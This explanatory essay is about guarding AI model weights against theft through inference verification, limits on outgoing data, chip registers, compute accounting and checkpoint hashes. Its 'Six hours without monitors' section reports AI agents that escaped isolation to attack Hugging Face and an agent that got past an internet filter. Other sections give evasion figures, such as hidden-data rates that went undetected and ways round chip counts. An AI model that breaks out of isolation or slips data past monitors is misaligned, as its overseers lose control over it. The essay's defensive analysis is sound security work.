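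The 1% guarantee holds only if the developer estimates q during a period when it knows the server is honest. If a thief is already changing answers during that period, the changes become part of the baseline. The developer must also estimate q again if the mix of questions, the hardware or the software changes.

The test servers also handled only one request at a time. According to Rinberg and colleagues, rounding differences most often come from changes in the number of simultaneous requests, so a busy commercial server would probably produce more harmless mismatches. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers, so tests by people who worked on neither method would be stronger evidence.

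Anthropic runs a prototype of inference verification on its commercial service. It also signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic says the project aims to ensure that answers come from the right weights and that nobody has tampered with them, but it does not claim to have measured how much hidden data could still get out.

### From bits to years

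These rates can be applied to the example service, assuming that the thief controls and receives all of its output:

| Hidden data | Bits per token | Amount per day | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the output | 16 | 200 GB | 10 days |
| 0.5% of the output, the 2025 bound | 0.08 | 1 GB | 5.5 years |
| Rate that mostly escaped on OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 580 MB | 9.4 years |
| Rate that always escaped on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 | 375 MB | 14.6 years |

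The last row uses 0.03, the highest rate that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried on that model for an attacker who knew the seed, and a somewhat higher rate might also have escaped detection. But the test was very short. Its 250 answers contained about 70,000 tokens, which at this rate could carry only about 265 bytes of hidden data. Nobody has shown that a thief could go undetected for the 14.6 years needed to send the file.

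Compression shortens all of these times. Brown and colleagues report a reduction by a factor of 16 to 100, but they ran their main tests on models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Even so, delays of years would be valuable to a developer whose model will be out of date by then, but they would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 32-byte encryption key could leave in about 30 answers of the length used in the tests. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then use the key to decrypt it.

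### Six hours without monitors

Monitors and barriers also fail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Neither incident was reported as a theft of weights, but both show that a software barrier may fail against an agent that looks for a way round it. A limit on the number of bytes sent out would not have stopped a short question to a chatbot, but it would have made it harder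 to send a 2-terabyte file by the same route.

Suppose that the software that monitors outgoing traffic fails from midnight to 6.00 and keeps no records. How much could have left depends on whatever else was limiting the traffic. The best evidence would be a physical limit, such as a network link that cannot carry data above a certain rate and that nobody can reconfigure from the servers. The maximum loss is then the rate multiplied by the length of the gap, which is 21,600 seconds:

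| Independent physical limit | Most that could leave in six hours | Share of a 2 TB file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 21.6 GB | About 1% |
| 5 MB/s | 108 GB | About 5% |
| 100 MB/s | 2,160 GB | All of it |

At 100 MB/s, the whole file could leave in just over five and a half hours. A limit of 1 MB/s would be much safer, and might suit an enclave where staff study a model and send out little data. It would be too low for the example service, which sends 2.3 MB/s on average and would need perhaps 5 MB/s to cope with busy hours.

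The limit counts as evidence only if it kept working when the monitors failed, for the same reason that inspectors put two different devices on a cask. If the limit is a setting in the monitoring software, whoever disabled the monitors could have raised it. A separate meter that counts bytes would also help. If it shows that only 3 GB left during the gap, the maximum loss falls from 21.6 GB to 3 GB.

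A failure of the verification server alone would do less damage, because the developer could recompute a sample of the night's answers the next day, provided the gateway had kept recording them. The example service would have sent about 50 GB in six hours, and if the 0.5% bound applied to it, no more than 250 MB could have been hidden data. As with the stored data at Chornobyl, the information would arrive late but intact. Checking the recorded answers could reveal whether someone had sent data out, which another scan of the weight file could not.

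### Adding up the gaps

A thief can't do much with 1% of a model, but can keep it and come back for more. At 1 MB/s, copying the whole file would take 93 six-hour gaps, or less than two years at one gap a week. At 5 MB/s, it would take 19 gaps.

The developer therefore needs a running total of the maximum amount of data that could have left since it created the model. Unlike random errors in a series of plutonium balances, these maximum losses do not cancel out, because a week without losses does not recover data that may have left earlier. The total should also include data that could leave while the monitors are working. At 375 MB a day, that is 137 GB a year, or about 7% of the file.

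The developer could start again from zero after training an entirely new model, but should not do so after slightly retraining an existing one, because the pieces a thief already had would still be useful.

The developer should compare the total with the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the original file. Rounded to four bits per parameter, the 2-terabyte model takes up 500 GB, which could be sent in 24 gaps at 1 MB/s. If hundredfold compression worked on a model of this size, a usable copy would take up only 20 GB and could be sent in a single gap. Before relying on the 1% figure, the developer would have to test how far it can compress its own model.

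### What a developer may conclude

A gap in the monitoring leaves the developer with one of several conclusions, depending on what other evidence survives:

| Evidence | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An independent limit held, and the running total is far below the smallest useful copy | No usable copy left over the network | Repair the monitors and add the maximum loss to the total |
| An independent limit held, but the running total is close to or above the smallest useful copy | A theft spread over several gaps is possible | Lower the limit and consider replacing the model |
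| The limit allowed a whole copy, or no independent record exists | Theft cannot be excluded | Treat custody as lost and look for other records |
| A meter or recomputed answers show data leaving without explanation | Theft may have taken place | Block the traffic and investigate |

The favourable conclusion in the top row covers only the network. Someone could have carried a drive out of the data centre during the same six hours, so the developer also needs the copy register and the door records. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027. Those records would help after a gap in monitoring, provided they did not depend on the system that had failed.

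A developer that can neither prove nor rule out a theft is in much the same position as the IAEA with Iran's uranium. But the developer judges its own custody, and it may be tempted to treat a lack of proof as a sign that the weights are safe. Setting the figures for each row in advance would make this harder.

Reporting rules could leave the same loophole. In a policy proposal of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) includes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights in its definition of a "Critical Safety Incident". This clearly covers a known theft, but a developer that merely couldn't rule one out might decide it had nothing to report. The IAEA's definition of an anomaly covers both situations, because it includes anything that stops inspectors from drawing a conclusion.

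## Accounting for chips and sealed machines

A thief can copy a weight file without leaving a shortage, but taking one of the chips that run it out of a data centre leaves one fewer chip there. Several researchers have therefore proposed accounting for AI chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement to limit AI training, assuming that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

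Such an agreement concerns what chips do, while a developer guarding its weights wants to know where the files are. The two problems overlap because weights are always stored on some device and nobody can use them without chips.

### Counting chips

In the simplest scheme, every data centre operator reports the number and location of its AI chips to a register, which is updated after each sale. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the chips is present. Like fuel assemblies, chips are separate items, so the difference between the register and the count should be zero.

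Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to develop:

| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Checking identifiers and counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Seals or tamper-evident packaging on chips | High | 1–5 years |
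| Locating chips by timing their replies to distant servers | High | 2–4 years |

These estimates assume strong political support. Even then, Scher and Thiergart expect the first register to be difficult to compile, because millions of chips are already in use with no central record that they know of.

The parties would also have to agree on what to count. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia "superchips" that include an AI processor and another 920 that contain only general-purpose processors. Two operators with identical machines might therefore report different totals, either 2,560 or 3,480 chips.

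Inspectors need identifiers as well as a count, since an operator could replace a missing chip with a cheap dummy. The operator could easily move a printed serial number to the dummy. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret key, so an inspector can check a chip's identity by sending it a random number to sign. Anyone who extracted the key could use another computer to produce the missing chip's signature. Scher and Thiergart warn that nobody knows how well existing chips protect these keys, and they think chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop.

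The size of the sample depends on how many missing chips would matter. For a data centre with 10,000 chips, the formula that inspectors use for drums of plutonium gives these numbers for a 90% chance of noticing a loss:

| Missing chips | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 100 | 228 |
| 16 | 1,341 |

The last row is realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, one of which would require monitoring starting at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

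### Doors, cables and hidden rooms

Chips also have to stay where inspectors counted them. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending everything that enters or leaves a data centre through a few entrances that both sides watch, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do under the START arms treaty. Most large sites already have fences and cameras, so the new part would be sharing control of them.

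Entrance checks that catch chips may miss model weights. A server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kg, but a drive that holds a 2-terabyte model fits in a pocket, so guards would have to search people as well as vehicles. Scher and Thiergart add that the parties could jointly monitor the network connections, which would make it harder to move weights out improperly.

Inside the building, inspectors would probably install their own cameras facing the chips. The cameras could show whether anyone had added, removed or swapped chips, or changed the cables between them.

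The cables matter because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange corrections to the parameters continually. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could still carry text answers to customers, but the groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could check the connections by looking at the equipment, without seeing any code or weights. The limit might be too strict for services that produce images or video, and it would lose much of its effect if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

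A hidden room would defeat all of these measures. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors compare a plant with the design information that the State has declared, and they could do the same in a data centre by measuring the walls and following power cables and cooling pipes. They could also draw up a balance for electricity:

unaccounted power = power supplied − power used by declared equipment

As with plutonium, a given amount of computing power is easiest to hide at the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 H100s) use about 10 MW, so a hidden room with 1,000 would use about 1 MW. Suppose a site receives 100 MW and its declared chips, cooling and lighting account for 99 MW. If the combined measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 1% of the supply, or 1 MW, the gap is not evidence of a hidden room. At a 10 MW site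 with the same relative uncertainty, a 1 MW gap would be ten standard deviations.

### What the chips did during a gap

Suppose that all monitoring at a data centre with 10,000 chips fails for 14 days. Afterwards, inspectors count the chips, check every identifier and find all 10,000 in place, but they don't know what the chips computed or which weights they held during those 14 days.

Inspectors can learn little about a chip's past use by examining it. Its working memory is empty once the power has been off, and a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors could learn something about past activity from the composition of plutonium and waste.

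How much a gap matters depends on its length. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training, 10,000 chips would reach the ceilings after these times:

| Ceiling (operations) | Proposals that use it | Time for 10,000 chips |
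|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | Just under 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | Nearly 8 years |

In 14 days, the chips could perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost five times the lowest ceiling and about half of the next one. Like conversion times in nuclear safeguards, these times determine how long inspectors can go without information. A developer worried about theft has much less time, because someone copying at 2 gigabytes a second could take a 2-terabyte file from the same machines in 17 minutes.

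An independent record could limit the uncertainty. If the chips draw 10 MW at full load and a separate meter recorded only 2 MW throughout the 14 days, most of them must have been idle or switched off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. Inspectors would then compare this estimate with the declared work they have been able to verify.

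This is known as compute accounting, and it resembles a material balance:

unverified chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours

In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are enough for 2.9 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a third of the lowest ceiling, so nobody could have broken the rule in that month alone. But a developer can pause training and resume it later, so after four such months the unverified hours would be enough for a run above the ceiling.

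### Hashes of training checkpoints

To verify a chip-hour, inspectors need evidence of what the chip was doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of the declared work. For training, this can be combined with hashes of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save as training proceeds:

1. The training software saves a checkpoint every hour, and the developer immediately sends its hash to the inspectors.
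2. After training, the developer declares the code and data it used.
3. The inspectors choose some of the hours at random, and the developer gives the trusted data centre the checkpoints from the beginning and end of each.
4. The trusted data centre confirms that the checkpoints match their hashes, repeats the training for each chosen hour and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The developer cannot invent a training history afterwards because the inspectors already have the hashes. Koopmanschap and Barten credit such methods, called proofs of training, to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit.

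Suppose a 30-day run has 720 hourly segments and the developer secretly used the chips for something else in 36 of them. Inspectors would have to repeat 45 segments for a 90% chance of including at least one of the 36. If the run used 10,000 chips, this would take 450,000 chip-hours, or nearly 19 days in a trusted data centre with 1,000 chips. The comparison in the last step also has to allow for small rounding differences, as it does when a verification server recomputes a model's answers.

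The method makes it harder to keep the weights secret in two ways. First, the developer has to store and guard 720 checkpoints until the inspectors have made their choice, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model. Second, the trusted data centre has to receive some of the checkpoints, together with the code. Unlike weighing a drum of plutonium, which gives an inspector only a measurement, receiving a checkpoint could let an inspector take the model itself. Ideally, the data centre would report only whether the work matched the declaration. Scher and Thiergart concede that building a data centre that both governments trust to do this would be a "tall order".

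If the developer has deleted a checkpoint, inspectors cannot recover it from its hash. They could still use the hash to identify an exact copy of the file if one turned up. The hash would not show what else the developer had trained, so inspectors have to rely on compute accounting for that.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and think that governments could eventually become confident in the result. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not been formally peer reviewed. They warn that a government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made considerable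 progress, and that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

The measures that depend on people could start sooner. An engineer who knows about a secret training run may decide, out of conscience, to report it. How well this works depends on how many people have to know about the run and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, much as the IAEA treats refusal as an anomaly.

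### The delivery to Los Alamos

In 2025, OpenAI placed a copy of one of its models inside a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 30 January 2025) announced that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model from the same series on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

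According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed guards. Vox's reporter visited the following January, so he was presumably relying on what people there told him. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, which would explain why OpenAI delivered the weights by hand.

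If Vox is right, the weights were already on Venado when it moved to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August, three months after the briefcases arrived, and reports that scientists initially used the system for a wide range of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory, however, announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 "after moving to a classified network earlier this year", which suggests that the move came first.

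The order matters for custody because a computer is vulnerable while it changes networks, much as spent fuel is while it moves between casks. Technicians reconnect cables and change accounts, and anyone who could read the files before the move may have kept a copy.

Vox describes the guards and the briefcases, but not whether OpenAI had encrypted the files, who installed them or what happened to the drives afterwards. Los Alamos National Laboratory did not mention the delivery in its announcement. Installing a model copies it, so once o3 was running on Venado, there was one copy on the machine, another on whatever had been in the briefcases, and at least one more at OpenAI. A copy register would need separate entries for the drives and for Venado, and a record of when somebody wiped or destroyed the drives.

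OpenAI had also lengthened its distribution list, which in October 2023 had included only Microsoft.

The machine is isolated from the internet, but scientists at the three laboratories can use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The laboratory keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data less accessible, on magnetic tapes that a robot fetches from a shelf. Storing the model that way would be impractical because hundreds of people may want to query it on the same day.

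### What seals on an offline machine can show

Suppose a developer wants to keep track of a copy on a machine like Venado. Before installation, an inspector records the serial number of every drive. After installation, the inspector seals the cabinets and unused sockets and sets up cameras that cover the room and the cables leaving it. A year later, all the seals are intact, the camera record is complete and every drive is in place.

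This would be good evidence that nobody had removed a drive, plugged one in or connected the machine to another network. Those are the main ways of taking a 2-terabyte file from an offline computer, so the inspector would learn far more than from counting files and checking their hashes. The evidence would also still be useful after some equipment failures. For example, if the cameras stopped for a night but the seals were intact, nobody could have reached the drives or sockets without defeating the seals.

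Seals can't show whether someone with permission to use the machine has read the file. John Walker, the US Navy spy, only had to photograph a key list that he was allowed to handle. His method works badly for a file as large as a model's weights. Written as text, a 2-terabyte file would have 4 trillion characters. At 5,000 characters per screen, a spy would need 800 million photographs, which would take 25 years at one per second. But software that displayed the file as dense patterns for a video camera would be much faster, so the machine should also log which programs read the weights. A spy could also capture the file's encryption key in a single photograph.

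Maintenance creates further risks. To replace a failed drive, a technician has to break a seal, and if the old drive leaves the building for repair, the weights may go with it. The simplest precaution is to destroy failed drives on site, in front of two people, and record their serial numbers. The whole machine eventually needs the same treatment. The head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Vox that a supercomputer now lasts about three to five years.

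A developer could go further and encrypt the weights so that only particular chips could decrypt them, inside a protected area that runs approved programs and hides the data from the machine's operators. Nvidia already offers a version of this protection. A thief who copied the encrypted file would also have to take one of the chips, and a count would reveal the missing chip. Counting the chips would therefore account for the weights almost as well as for the hardware.

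But a thief who extracted the key from a chip could leave the chip in place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to stop a capable government from extracting the key. The protection would also cover only the copy on that machine. OpenAI had its own copies of o3, and a seal at Los Alamos could not reveal whether those had been stolen. If the model turned up on a foreign server, an unbroken record at Los Alamos would help investigators rule out the laboratory as the source.

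Some models cannot stay on one machine because several sites train them together. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype, unrelated to OpenAI's model, that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have trained on their separate datasets. In each round, the data stay in place while software sends new copies of the updated weights between the laboratories and averages them. The laboratories have a written agreement on how to transfer the weights. For such a model, a seal on each machine would be less useful than a record of every transfer.

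### Chips outside the register

The case for chip accounting depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants produce the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory they need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at these companies could count new chips at the source. The IAEA has no such independent count of centrifuge rotors in Iran.

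Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips with a seriousness "similar to nuclear materials". The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare show which parts of the nuclear method researchers have borrowed:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
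| Detecting illegal trade in chips | 2 |

The proposals are less independent than these numbers suggest, since Scher is an author of two of them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that researchers have paid more attention to controlling known data centres than to finding hidden ones or keeping new chips out of the wrong hands. North Korea showed the danger of this imbalance in 1992, when the disputed plutonium was neither in the records nor in the store.

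The number of chips outside any register could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million, or 5% of the total. A million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips each.

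Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. The data centres that Epoch had located contained only 15% of the chips, although it had searched only for large sites. Smaller ones are much harder to recognise from above:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
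| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

The limit of about 10,000 is uncertain because it comes from one test, in which Joshua Clymer's software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. However, the test did not include sites that somebody had tried to hide, and they cannot rule out deliberately concealed data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

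The number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability is also falling, because developers keep finding ways to train with less computing. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change, but a similar threshold for chips would have to keep falling. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 300 in five years. A secret site of that size would look like any other commercial building, and smugglers would have to divert far fewer chips to equip it. Newer methods also let chips in separate places work together, so one project could use several small sites.

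Koopmanschap and Barten have doubts about hardware control but regard it as a promising approach. They point out that if every new chip were tracked from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips made before an agreement began, and those would gradually fail with age. Governments could also halt production as a last resort. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the graphics chips in gaming computers, and they do not consider whether governments would accept such intrusive controls.

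Geoff Fairchild, who helps run the AI office at Los Alamos, told Vox that governments could tightly control uranium and plutonium in the early nuclear age, when only a handful of people understood the technology. He said that everybody now knows what is going on in AI, and that much of the work is open. A register of chips could make it harder to train a very large model in secret, although it would not restrict that knowledge.

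A thief with stolen weights needs far fewer chips, because running a model takes much less computing than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a 2-terabyte model. If the thief rounds the parameters to four bits, seven are enough. Seven is less than half the number of chips at which the strictest of the eight proposals would begin monitoring.
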